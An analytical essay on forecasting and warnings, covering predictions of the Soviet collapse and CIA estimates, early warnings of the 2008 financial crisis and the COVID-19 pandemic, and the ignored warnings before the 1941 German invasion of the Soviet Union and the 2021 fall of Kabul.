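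People disagree about who foresaw the collapse partly because they treat three events as one, when someone could foresee one and miss the other two. The Soviet economy slowed for decades and then fell apart around 1990. The communist governments of Eastern Europe lost power in the autumn of 1989. The Soviet state had broken up into fifteen countries by the end of December 1991, after hardliners tried and failed to overthrow its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that August.

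### Economy, empire and state

Economic decline was the easiest to forecast. MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, quotes what the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, told Congress in June 1977. Turner said that the Soviet Union had kept growing by adding labour and capital to make up for using them inefficiently, and that it could not do so for another ten years. In 1979 he called a continued fall in the growth rate "inevitable through most of the 1980s". The demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet statistics to show that infant mortality was rising and that adults were dying younger. (Other demographers later argued that better registration of deaths explained part of the rise in infant mortality.)

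But economic decline is weak evidence that a state will break up. In the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, a 1999 collection of declassified papers, the agency's historian Benjamin Fischer quotes a former Soviet economist's observation that many countries have poor economies but few political systems collapse in peacetime. Walder (1994) recalls that a few years before the collapse, observers could be struck by how little such deep problems seemed to shake the communist regimes. When Gorbachev took office in 1985, most observers expected the economy to muddle through for another decade or two. Fischer says most experts now think Gorbachev's reforms caused the economic crisis rather than resulting from it. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Domestic Gambles and Instability in the USSR*, written in September 1989, already blamed him for much of the budget deficit and the shortages. Turner therefore correctly forecast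 slower growth, but not the crisis of 1990.

The fate of Eastern Europe was harder to predict because it depended on whether Moscow would send troops, as it had done in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In September 1989, weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, CIA analysts expected Moscow's troubles at home to speed up the decay of communist rule in the region. Fischer finds that American estimates often anticipated an event but misjudged how long it would take. No estimate in the collection mentions Soviet consent to a united Germany inside NATO.

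After the Solidarity movement won the Polish elections of June 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and his aide Sergei Tarasenko concluded that the Soviet Union would lose its allies and then break up. This account was published in the 1990s, so hindsight may have made their prediction seem clearer than it was.

### The quarrel over the CIA's record

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the CIA's most prominent critic, argued that the agency had overestimated the Soviet economy for decades and so missed the collapse. He had himself told the Senate in January 1980 that the breakup of the Soviet empire might be the defining event of the decade. In a 1995 editorial, the *New York Times* accused the agency of mistaking an "economic wreck" for an economic power.

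Critics often cite the CIA's estimate that Soviet output had once reached almost 60% of American output. Analysts have to value both countries' output at the same prices, and Soviet output looked larger at American prices than at Soviet ones because each country makes relatively more of what is cheap at home. The CIA took the geometric mean of the two results, which differed by more than 25 percentage points. Results of 48% and 74%, for example, would give about 60%. A panel of outside economists commissioned by the House intelligence committee in 1991 criticised this practice because readers took the single figure as more exact than it was. MacEachin concedes that the agency also made too little allowance for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

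The CIA made a worse mistake in its *World Factbook* for 1987, which gave East Germany a slightly higher output per person than West Germany. Two analysts had converted the figures into dollars by different methods, and nobody had reconciled the results. Another CIA handbook that year put West Germany 32% ahead, but the real gap was probably much larger.

MacEachin ran the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989, so he was defending his own work, and he chose the extracts he published. But the outside economists agreed with him on the main point, finding it hard to believe that anyone who had read the CIA's annual public reports since 1975 could think they described a booming economy. The March 1989 paper that gave the 60% figure also put Soviet consumption per person at about a third of the American level and compared the economy to that of a developing country.

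MacEachin asks whether readers would have drawn a different conclusion if estimates had put the Soviet economy at 40% of the size of the American one instead of 60%. The military burden, for one thing, would have looked heavier. Soviet military spending equal to 9% of American output would take up 15% of the Soviet economy at the higher estimate, but 22.5% at the lower one. The estimated size of the economy therefore affected judgements of how long the Soviet Union could keep up the arms race.

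The economist Anders Åslund objected to the CIA's growth figures, arguing that Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense if the economy had really grown by nearly 2% a year between 1980 and 1985. MacEachin replies that the CIA's measure included weapons, useless construction and goods nobody bought, so output could grow while life got worse. This is a good answer, but the growth rate alone could easily have misled a reader.

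The table shows how estimates of the Soviet state's stability changed. Entries marked "all agencies" come from National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | CIA | Police powers should let the regime "contain and suppress open dissent" |
| November 1985 | All agencies | Tensions might threaten stability "at some unforeseeable future time" |
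| April 1989 | CIA | Nationalist movements "could threaten to tear the system apart" |
| September 1989 | CIA | Gorbachev's long-term chances are "doubtful at best" |
| November 1989 | All agencies | Gorbachev is "relatively secure" for two years |
| November 1990 | All agencies | The old communist order "is in its death throes" |
| April 1991 | CIA | "Preparations for dictatorial rule have begun" |
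| May 1991 | CIA | The current political system "is doomed" |

The extracts refute the charge that the CIA did not notice Soviet decline, but they are much weaker evidence that it foresaw the collapse. Analysts wrote "could" and "might" without giving probabilities, and no event could have proved the 1985 judgement wrong. MacEachin also credits his office with forecasting Gorbachev's purge of the party leadership on 30 September 1988. Three days earlier, its analysts had written that there was a "good chance" he would retreat from some of his radical proposals, and also a "good chance" that his rivals would move against him or that he would move first. The memo was bound to look prescient because it covered all these possibilities.

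The joint estimate of November 1989 was more confident. All the agencies thought it most likely that Gorbachev would continue his reforms with some retreats, but the CIA's deputy director for intelligence dissented, according to the CIA collection. Gorbachev was still in office two years later, but by then he had little left to govern. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* reports that the CIA doubted his prospects more than the other agencies did, and that its Soviet office doubted them most.

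### "The Soviet Cauldron"

By the spring of 1991, White House officials were worried enough to ask what might follow Gorbachev. On 10 April, Gompert and Hewett asked the CIA for a closely held analysis of what could trigger a change of leader (*The Gorbachev Succession*, 1991). On 25 April, George Kolt, then head of the Office of Soviet Analysis, sent the National Security Council a memo called "The Soviet Cauldron".

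Kolt wrote that central planning had broken down for good, and that the leaders of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB (the Soviet security service) were preparing to use force in politics. He thought a coup would probably fail in the long run and might fail at once. In August the heads of those three institutions launched a coup, which collapsed within three days.

This was a good warning because Kolt identified, four months ahead, the kind of event and the people who might carry it out, although he gave no date. The National Interest points out that anyone who doubted a coup was coming had to explain why the hardliners were taking such risky and costly steps. The departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria in 1973 was a telling sign for the same reason.

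Kolt was less successful at predicting what would follow. He expected supporters of a more open political system to prevail by the end of the decade, even if there was a coup, but Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was dominant within days of the coup's failure. In May the CIA forecast a major shift of power to the republics within a year unless a coup prevented it. The coup instead hastened the shift, and the central government ceased to exist within months.

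Former officials disagree about how much of this reached them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the CIA told President George H. W. Bush in May that Gorbachev was politically finished, while his administration was still trying to keep Gorbachev in power. This is hard to call a failure to respond, because Washington could not have held the Soviet Union together. Bush's advisers had also decided by March that it was time to secure the agreements they had already won from Moscow, which was a sensible use of a warning.

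### Four people who said it would fall

*Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) collected earlier predictions by people outside government. Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1970. He thought the regime was too rigid to renew itself and that educated professionals wanted the rule of law. He expected workers to revolt if living standards stopped rising, and the non-Russian nations to break away. He was right about the rigidity and the nationalism. But he expected a long war with China to bring on the crisis and violent anarchy to follow it, and he took his date from George Orwell's novel.

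The French demographer Emmanuel Todd relied more on statistics. In *The Final Fall* (1976) he treated rising infant mortality as a sign that the Soviet system was failing, and predicted that it would collapse in ten, twenty or thirty years. The collapse in 1991 fell within that range, but so would one in 1986 or 2006. His evidence for the poor health of Soviet society was clearer than his evidence for how poor health would bring down a government.

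The American sociologist Randall Collins wrote an analysis predicting Soviet decline in 1980, but had trouble getting it into academic journals and published it in a book in 1986. He argued that the Soviet Union had taken on more territory and military commitments than it could support, and that its elite had lost faith in communism. He expected Russia to lose control of the Baltic republics, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia once its central power broke down, and he thought extensive decline very likely before the twenty-first century. He named the right regions but misjudged Russia's role. Under Yeltsin, the Russian republic helped dismantle the central government instead of collapsing with it.

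Bernard Levin, a columnist for the London *Times*, wrote in September 1977 that the men who would end the Soviet system were already serving it as model officials. He believed they had privately admitted the truth about their country, and would rise until they recognised one another and no longer needed to pretend. He said it was useless to guess when this would happen, but suggested 14 July 1989, the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille, "for neatness' sake". The fall of so many communist governments that year therefore does not show that he foresaw the timing.

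### Telling foresight from luck

We remember these writers because the Soviet Union fell. To see what luck alone could produce, suppose 1,000 people had each picked a year for the collapse at random from 1950 to 1999. About 20 would have picked 1991, and about 100 would have come within two years of it. If each had also picked one of ten possible causes at random, about ten of those 100 would have had the right cause too. A researcher who looked after 1991 for people who had predicted the collapse would find those ten and might never hear of the other 990.

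A forecast is better evidence of foresight if it describes in detail how the event will happen, and most people at the time would have thought those details unlikely. By that standard, Levin's account of the mechanism is the most impressive. He described preference falsification inside the ruling party, when most observers expected either a revolt from below or no change at all. High officials did open up the system in the late 1980s, but Levin imagined leaders who knew they were ending it, whereas Gorbachev was trying to save it. Levin was also wrong to rule out strikes and gunfire. Miners went on strike in 1989, and Soviet forces killed demonstrators in Lithuania and Latvia in January 1991.

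Collins's argument has the advantage of being much easier to test on other cases than Levin's insight about one set of officials. Collins applied general principles about the size and reach of states, so other researchers can apply them to other empires and count the errors.

A forecaster's other predictions matter too. Moynihan's 1980 warning looks good, but in October 1984 he announced that the Soviet Union had already collapsed as a society and that the Cold War was over. Together, his statements show that he understood how weak the country was but had little idea when it would fall. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later avoided selective memory by collecting experts' forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes and scoring all of them.

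### Did theories of international relations fail?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in the winter of 1992–93 that the end of the Cold War was large enough to be a fair test of any theory of world politics that claimed to forecast, and that the leading theories had failed it. According to *Understanding the End of the Cold War* (Kitchen 2010), Gaddis blamed scholars' deterministic approach. In a passage that Lipset and Bence quote, Gaddis says that social scientists had copied the methods of the natural sciences just as natural scientists were learning to accept irregularity and unpredictability. He concluded that the supposedly scientific approach forecast no better than the older methods it was meant to replace.

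Some political scientists replied that theories yield only conditional predictions. Researchers who believed that democracies rarely fight one another, for instance, had expected tension to ease if the Soviet Union became more democratic. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union became more democratic, which was the surprising part.

*Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* shifts the blame to Western specialists on the Soviet system and away from realism, the theory that states act mainly to protect their power and security. That shift seems right. A theory of how states treat one another can't be expected to predict that one of them will dissolve from within, although it might have been expected to predict how a declining superpower would behave.

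Gaddis also tested the theories against a single event, which is little evidence against a theory that gives probabilities. But most of the theories gave no probabilities, so nobody could score them. Even with hindsight, scholars have not agreed on the cause of the collapse. Dobson and Marsh note that the two most common explanations, a skilful American victory and decay inside the Soviet system, are hard to reconcile.

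### Why the specialists did worse

Lipset and Bence argue that specialists' two main models of the Soviet Union both made its end hard to imagine. Scholars of the 1950s used the totalitarian model, in which a single party controlled every organisation through propaganda, surveillance and terror, so it was hard to see how serious change could begin. In the 1970s many turned to a pluralist model, in which the government balanced the demands of different interest groups. A government that could adapt like this seemed not to need fundamental change.

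Politics affected these judgements. Lipset and Bence say that many specialists leaned to the left and were reluctant to believe that a planned economy couldn't work, while Levin, Moynihan and President Ronald Reagan were ready to believe the worst. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because conservatives also thought the regime too strong to fall from within. Lipset and Bence also argue, more convincingly, that scholars took the Soviet Union's survival for granted and studied what kept it stable, while its critics looked for what might break it.

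They support this with a 1969 book in which fourteen contributors discussed the Soviet future. Four of the six non-academics thought collapse a serious possibility, compared with two of the eight academics. This fits their argument but is weak evidence, because a split at least this favourable to the non-academics would occur by chance about 16% of the time even if being an academic made no difference.

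What specialists wrote in 1987, when Gorbachev's reforms were well under way, is a better clue. William Odom, a senior Soviet analyst in the US Army, saw that real reform would change the whole system and that Gorbachev had almost no chance of controlling it. He inferred that Gorbachev wanted something more limited. Odom was right about what reform would do, but he wrongly assumed that Gorbachev understood it too. American analysts had made a similar mistake in 1962, when they expected Khrushchev to see the risks of putting missiles in Cuba as they did.

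### Bad figures, bad theory or chance?

Feshbach found signs of decay in published Soviet figures, and the CIA described a failing economy even while it overestimated the economy's size, so false statistics were not the main problem. Better economic data would have made the military burden clearer, but would not have shown whether party officials still believed in the system or whether soldiers would fire on a crowd.

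The main failure was one of theory, because before 1989 few specialists had a model in which a ruler could destroy his own regime by trying to repair it. Gorbachev let people criticise the government and then vote, which weakened the party before any other institution could take its place, and nationalists in the republics took advantage. Scholars still disagree about why this was fatal. The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* attributes the collapse largely to changes in a society that had been growing more independent of the state. Commentary's *Russia's Chance* argues nearly the opposite, that seventy years of communism had left only isolated individuals, so the leaders found no society to share power with. Either explanation would have led an analyst in 1987 to take the risks of reform more seriously.

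No theory could have predicted the date of the collapse. MacEachin points out that Gorbachev's rise was not inevitable, and that shortly beforehand the American embassy in Moscow thought Viktor Grishin, the city's party boss, was the leading contender. The coup might have gone differently if Yeltsin had not won an election two months earlier, or if military commanders had been willing to attack the parliament building where he led the resistance. On 1 December about 90% of Ukrainian voters backed independence, and a week later Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

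By the spring of 1991 a careful forecaster could have said that the old system was unlikely to survive and that the Baltic republics would probably leave. The complete disappearance of the Soviet state by the end of the year was much less certain. Gorbachev was about to sign a treaty giving the republics more power when the August coup began, and without the coup a looser union might have lasted for a time.

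## Why did warnings of a financial crisis and a pandemic change so little?

Nobody who warned of a financial crash before 2008, or of a pandemic before 2020, could say when it would come. Such warnings can still be useful, as Kolt's was before the Soviet coup. A bank can hold more capital, and a health ministry can store more masks, without knowing when they will be needed. The financial warnings changed little because most people who could have acted on them thought they were wrong. Governments had accepted the pandemic warnings for years but had not done enough about them.

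### Rajan at Jackson Hole

The financial crisis began in 2007 with losses on American mortgages, many of which had gone to borrowers with poor credit. Banks had packaged these loans into securities and sold them around the world. As the securities lost value, lenders stopped trusting one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and a deep recession spread across most rich countries.

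In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to review Alan Greenspan's eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. Rajan (2005, in *The Greenspan Era*), then research director of the International Monetary Fund, argued there that changes in financiers' pay had made a catastrophe more likely, though still improbable. Bank managers in the 1950s earned fairly fixed salaries, so they gained little by taking risks. Modern investment managers gained more from beating their rivals than they lost by falling behind. This encouraged them to take "tail" risks, which pay well in most years but very occasionally cause enormous losses.

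Suppose a manager sells guarantees that earn 3% in most years but have a 1-in-20 chance each year of losing 60%. He loses money on average, yet he has a 77% chance of getting through five years without a loss. A manager who takes no such risk has a 100% chance. Five calm years are only 1.3 times as likely with the safe manager as with the risky one, so investors can learn very little from them about which kind of manager they have.

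Rajan added that managers copy one another because nobody loses their job for failing along with everyone else. He also warned that banks might not be able to rescue the markets, because they kept the riskiest slice of the loans they packaged and increasingly needed active markets to hedge their own positions. He proposed that top managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

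Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied to Rajan in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He set out what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which held that new financial products spread risk among more people and so made the whole system sturdier. He pointed out that output and inflation had varied much less for twenty years, and that lenders had held up well when share prices fell in 2001–03. He also expected employers to stop their managers from chasing short-term gains. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided" (Kansas City Fed, 2005).

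Rajan had already answered the point about share prices by noting that a shock to credit might do far more damage than a shock to shares. The long calm was also poor evidence, for the same reason as the manager's five good years. Both critics rejected Rajan's theory and did not rely on the lack of a date, so giving one would probably not have persuaded them.

### The warning from Basel

Two years earlier, at the same conference, two economists from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had come closer to offering a way to measure the danger. Greenspan was in the audience, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *They saw the crash coming*. Borio and White (2004) argued in *Whither monetary and financial stability?* that low inflation could hide a dangerous boom. When lending is lightly regulated and the central bank reacts only to inflation, credit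 and asset prices can push each other up for years before it raises interest rates. Japan, the Nordic countries and several East Asian economies had all grown fast and steadily before their banking crises.

Their test used two gaps. The credit gap is the number of percentage points by which the ratio of private credit to national output exceeds its long-run trend. The share-price gap is the percentage by which inflation-adjusted share prices exceed their trend. Both trends used only data officials would have had at the time. The test gave a warning when the credit gap exceeded 4 points and the share-price gap exceeded 60% at the same time.

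| Sign | Crises signalled three to five years ahead | False signals relative to true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Credit gap alone | 80% | 0.19 |
| Share-price gap alone | 73% | 0.12 |
| Both together | 73% | 0.02 |

The last column is roughly the inverse of a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is about 5 for the credit gap alone and about 50 for the two gaps together, which is very strong evidence. But the sample contained only 15 crises, in 20 industrial countries between 1974 and 1999, and thresholds that fit those crises may not fit the next one.

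Later researchers tested this kind of indicator on the 2008 crisis. Borio and Drehmann, in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, added property prices and found the signals "fairly successful", including for the United States. *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress* (2013) presents a model that would have given a warning for the United States in the second quarter of 2006, five quarters before money markets seized up. Beutel (2018) found that conventional statistical models could have predicted the crisis in many countries. These researchers all kept the crisis out of the data used to fit their models, but they chose what to measure after they knew what had gone wrong.

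Such models also raise many false alarms. *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England publication, reports that up to 90% of a model's predictions of banking crises were wrong, although the model did better after 2005. But if crises begin in 2% of years, an alarm that is right one time in ten still means the risk is five times the average, which may justify asking banks for more capital.

Balzli and Schiessl (2009) write in *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* that central bankers preferred Greenspan's view to White's. That was easy during the boom, because acting on White's view would have meant raising interest rates while inflation was low.

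### What the models left out

The Federal Reserve's staff economists prepare forecasts for the committee that sets interest rates. In December 2007, the month a recession began, they did not expect one. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers failed, they still expected growth to pick up gradually over the next year, and the committee left its interest rate at 2%. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009.

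Before the financial crisis, economists had plenty of data on house prices and mortgage defaults, but their main models gave banks almost no role. In a standard model, households and firms decided how much to spend and invest, and the central bank influenced those decisions by setting interest rates. One person's debt was another's asset, so the two cancelled out and total debt hardly mattered.

The total matters when the borrowers are banks. Suppose a bank owns $100 of securities, bought with $96 of borrowed money and $4 of its own capital, so its assets are 25 times its capital. If the securities fall by 1%, it has $99 of assets and $3 of capital. To return to 25 times, it must cut its assets to $75 by selling $24 worth. Other banks holding the same securities then suffer losses and have to sell too. A forecaster whose model leaves out bank balance sheets will see only the initial $1 loss.

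Many economists were also watching for a different crisis. *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, from Columbia's Committee on Global Thought, describes how they concentrated on balances between nations, especially between America and China. But a European bank could take on a large risk by borrowing dollars in New York and spending them on American mortgage securities, without changing the net flow between the two continents.

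The data were also scattered, because banks traded many of the new contracts privately. Each firm knew its own positions, but no one could add them all up. A bank that had bought insurance on its mortgage securities could not see how many other banks relied on the same insurer. In 2005 Rajan had said that bankers should be asking where their risks were held. Regulators had little reason to demand the figures while they held the mistaken theory that spreading risk made the system safer.

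### The Queen's question and Bezemer's twelve

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question, and Besley and Hennessy (2009) sent her its answer in a letter, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They said many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and severity. They mainly blamed "a failure of the collective imagination". One big bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, yet most risk calculations covered only separate parts of the financial business, and no authority was responsible for the whole.

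This answer describes the scattered data well, but it understates the theory's part in the failure, since Rajan and the BIS had imagined the danger in some detail and their colleagues had argued against them. Hodgson thought the answer inadequate and organised a rival letter, which criticised economists' narrow mathematical training (*Letter to the Queen*).

*No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) identifies twelve people who predicted the financial crisis. To qualify, each had to have published the prediction, explained the reasoning, linked a fall in property prices to a recession and given some idea of the timing. The timing requirement excluded both Rajan and Borio.

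Some people always predict a crash, so a correct warning may be a lucky guess. City AM's opinion piece *Ignore the cranks* argues that with so many cranks saying so many things, one of them is bound to guess right. Bezemer called this problem the "stopped clock syndrome". He answered that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas his twelve forecasters shared a concern with debt and with the balance sheets of households, firms and governments.

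That answer only partly works, because people who worry about debt tend to share a theory and to forecast crashes whether or not one is near. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, said in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", but prices rose for about five more years. Bezemer also counted Stephen Keen, who in 2006 expected a recession in Australia. Bezemer based this on official forecasts made in early 2009, but Australia then avoided a recession. He did not count the failed predictions of everyone else who reasoned in this way.

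Wynne Godley has the best claim on the list to have foreseen the financial crisis, because he used an explicit accounting model and gave numbers. In January 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office projected average growth of 2.85% a year until 2010. Godley and his colleagues called this kind of projection "wildly implausible" because it required households to keep borrowing more against houses that were losing value. That April they forecast that growth would slow almost to zero by 2008 and then recover, but the downturn was worse than they predicted.

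### A danger everyone had accepted

Few officials disputed that a pandemic would come. In 2008 the US National Intelligence Council described how a new respiratory disease might spread around the world by 2025, and named the coronavirus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic as one type of germ that could cause such a pandemic. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. Between January and August 2019 American officials ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, based on a scenario in which travellers brought a new influenza from China and 586,000 Americans died. They found shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge.

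Faulty theory did contribute to Britain's failures. Officials planned for influenza, which they did not expect to be able to stop, and their 2017 public risk register suggested that any other new infection might kill up to 100 people in the country. They therefore had little capacity for mass testing and contact tracing. American planners had less excuse for their shortage of masks, which they would also have needed in an influenza pandemic.

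In October 2019 researchers in the United States and Britain published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics and pandemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th. The World Health Organization later estimated that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 140 more deaths a year per 100,000 people than normal and Britain about 110 more, while New Zealand had fewer than normal.

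The index had some value. South Korea ranked ninth and did well, and a 2023 study, by a team that included some of the index's creators, found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality after adjusting for age and unreported deaths. But the scores mostly measured laboratories, laws and plans, and could not measure whether a government would use them in time.

### January and February 2020

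On 31 December 2019 Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, and Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from there. For the next three weeks the evidence was poor, partly because Chinese officials played down signs that the disease was spreading between people. On 14 January the WHO was still passing on China's statement that it had found no clear evidence of such spread.

Simple arithmetic could fill some of the gap. By 17 January, Thailand and Japan had found three infected travellers from Wuhan, where the official count was 41. Researchers at Imperial College London noted that about 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people. If an infected person could be detected for ten days, the chance of them flying abroad in that time was 3,300 × 10 ÷ 19 million, or about 0.17%. Three cases abroad therefore implied roughly 1,700 in the city, few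 of whom could have caught the disease at one market.

China confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January 2020 and locked down Wuhan three days later. On 24 January doctors reported that six of the first 41 patients had died, and on 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency. *This virus is our Pearl Harbor, a catastrophic failure*, an opinion column from that April reposted by HotAir, applied Wohlstetter's account of buried signals to the pandemic. The comparison is loose because the signals she described were scattered among secret files, whereas the key evidence about the virus was public by the end of January.

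Most Western governments then lost a month. The United States restricted entry from China, but its first test kits were faulty, and until late February it mainly tested travellers and their contacts. The low number of cases it found was weak evidence that the virus wasn't spreading, because it tested hardly anyone else. South Korea had changed its law after an outbreak in 2015 so that it could approve tests quickly. It approved one on 4 February and was testing thousands of people a day by the end of the month.

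### Few cases, then too many

Suppose a region has 1,024 free hospital beds and one patient with a new disease, and the number of patients doubles every three days, about as fast as in Britain in March 2020.

| Day | Patients | Beds filled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32 | 3% |
| 21 | 128 | 12.5% |
| 27 | 512 | 50% |
| 30 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 33 | 2,048 | 200% |

On day 15, halfway to the day the hospitals fill up, they still look empty. If people reach hospital nine days after they catch the disease, the next nine days' patients are already infected, and the number of patients will double three more times even if a lockdown stops every new infection at once. To keep the hospitals from overflowing after day 30, the lockdown has to start by day 21, when seven out of eight beds are still free. Waiting one more week would mean about five times as many patients.

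People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave volunteers a short series of numbers, such as a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years after that. The answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, two thirds of the volunteers often gave less than a tenth of the right figure, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

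Joris Lammers and colleagues ran three experiments with Americans in late March 2020. In the first, 200 people tended to picture the coronavirus spreading in a straight line over time. In the other two, with about 400 people each, those told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of its growth and were more willing to support social distancing. The two sets of results conflict on whether instruction works, perhaps because it is easier to correct people's picture of a current epidemic than to teach them to extrapolate well.

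The bias probably explains public complacency better than official delay. Ministers had epidemiologists who could do the calculation for them. They also had a reason to wait, because closing schools and businesses while the hospitals were still quiet was certain to do enormous harm.

### What an undated warning needs

Warnings of the financial crisis changed little mainly because regulators relied on a wrong theory, which also kept them from collecting the data they lacked. In the pandemic, the main failure was in how governments responded, although Britain's influenza plans also rested on a wrong theory and China withheld evidence in the first weeks. More persuasive evidence might have helped Rajan, but it would have done little for the officials who ran Crimson Contagion, because their colleagues already agreed with them.

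A useful undated warning explains how the harm would happen and gives a rough probability over a stated period, so that others can score it later. It also names a sign to watch, the level at which someone must act, and who must act. The action has to be affordable even if the event is years away, and how small a risk can justify it depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Rajan explained the mechanism and proposed a remedy, but he gave no threshold for acting. The pandemic exercises produced lists of shortages but did not oblige anyone to pay to fix them.

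In 2010 banking regulators turned the credit gap from Basel into a standing rule of this kind. Under their guide, banks should start building extra capital when the gap passes 2 percentage points, rising to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. National authorities can still overrule the guide, and they will be most tempted to do so during a boom.

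## Why did explicit warnings fail in 1941, in Kabul and in Ukraine?

Joseph Stalin's own agents gave him dates for the German invasion of 1941, and in February 2022 President Joe Biden said publicly that Russia would attack Ukraine within days. Nobody could have told a finance minister in 2005 or a health minister in 2019 even the month in which to expect the financial crisis or the pandemic. In the summer of 2021, American officials feared that the Afghan government would fall, but thought they had months to get people out.

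Pearce argues in *Strategic Blindness* that intelligence agencies gave credible warnings before the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union and the fall of Kabul, and that leaders chose not to act. But Stalin's head of military intelligence told him that most of the warnings were false, and American agencies badly misjudged how fast Kabul would fall.

### Stalin waits for an ultimatum

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million men, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. On the first day it destroyed more than 1,000 Soviet aircraft, most of them on the ground.

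Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, counted 84 warnings of the German attack on the Soviet Union in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973). They came from the British and American governments and from Soviet spies such as Richard Sorge, who had friends in the German embassy in Tokyo, and Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German air ministry. The 84 were not all independent, because diplomats and journalists repeated one another's rumours. The warnings also gave different dates. Hitler had planned to attack in mid-May and then postponed, so some agents who had been right about the plan looked unreliable when May passed without an attack.

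German officers spread a cover story that the troops in the east were resting and training out of reach of British bombers before an invasion of England. As the armies grew, rumours spread that Hitler would first present demands, perhaps for Ukrainian grain or Caucasian oil, and fight only if Stalin refused. These rumours were plausible because Hitler had made demands before he moved against Czechoslovakia and Poland. Whaley argued that the deception worked by making Stalin confident of the wrong thing rather than by confusing him.

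An army gathering to back up an ultimatum looks much like one gathering to attack without notice. As with the CIA's belief about the Shah, evidence against Stalin's theory would therefore come too late, with the attack itself.

Stalin also doubted that Hitler would start a second war before beating Britain, and bad data supported this belief. At the end of May, Soviet military intelligence thought Germany had slightly more divisions facing Britain than facing the Soviet Union. Its figure for those facing Britain was about twice the real number.

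Stalin had some reason to distrust Winston Churchill, who sent him a warning in April. Britain badly needed an ally and might have sent the same message whether or not a German attack was coming. This objection did not apply to Stalin's own agents in Berlin. On 17 June his state security chief forwarded a report from one of them, Schulze-Boysen, that preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. Stalin scrawled an obscenity on it and called the source a "disinformer".

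The people who reported to Stalin knew that disagreeing with him could be dangerous. He had removed Ivan Proskurov, the blunt head of military intelligence, in 1940, and the secret police shot Proskurov in October 1941. In March 1941 Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, sent Stalin a report that included a fairly accurate outline of the German plan but concluded that most of the talk of war that spring was disinformation from the British or perhaps the Germans. Stalin could learn nothing from that reassuring conclusion if Golikov was frightened enough to write it whatever he believed.

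Late on 21 June, Stalin's generals persuaded him to alert the border districts. The order warned of a possible attack on 22 or 23 June but told troops not to respond to provocations, and many units received it after the bombing had begun. Stalin feared that mobilising would bring on the war he hoped to delay, as he thought it had in 1914. That fear might justify keeping the reserves at home, but it doesn't justify leaving aircraft parked in rows.

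### Kabul, from years to days

In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its forces from Afghanistan in a deal with the Taliban, the Islamist movement it had driven from power in 2001. President Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. Newspapers reported the following American estimates of how long the Afghan government would survive.

| Date in 2021 | Reported estimate | Time until Kabul fell |
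|---|---|---|
| Late March | The Taliban could control most of the country in two to three years | Under five months |
| Late June | The government could fall six to twelve months after the withdrawal | Under eight weeks |
| About 11 August | The Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 | Four days |

The estimates were secret, and reporters may have left out some of the conditions attached to them. Still, the agencies seem to have revised them in the right direction each time, but never by enough. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August.

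On paper, the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police against perhaps 75,000 Taliban. Biden cited these figures in July 2021 when he called a complete Taliban takeover "highly unlikely". Some of the 300,000 existed only on payrolls. A worse problem was that each commander's willingness to fight depended on whether he expected others to fight, as in Kuran's model of revolution. The Taliban negotiated surrenders district by district, and each surrender made the next easier. A forecaster who assumes that an army loses ground at a steady rate will predict such a collapse too late.

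The data were also getting worse. By 2019, the American-led command had stopped assessing which side controlled each district, and much of what the troops knew about Afghan morale was lost when they left.

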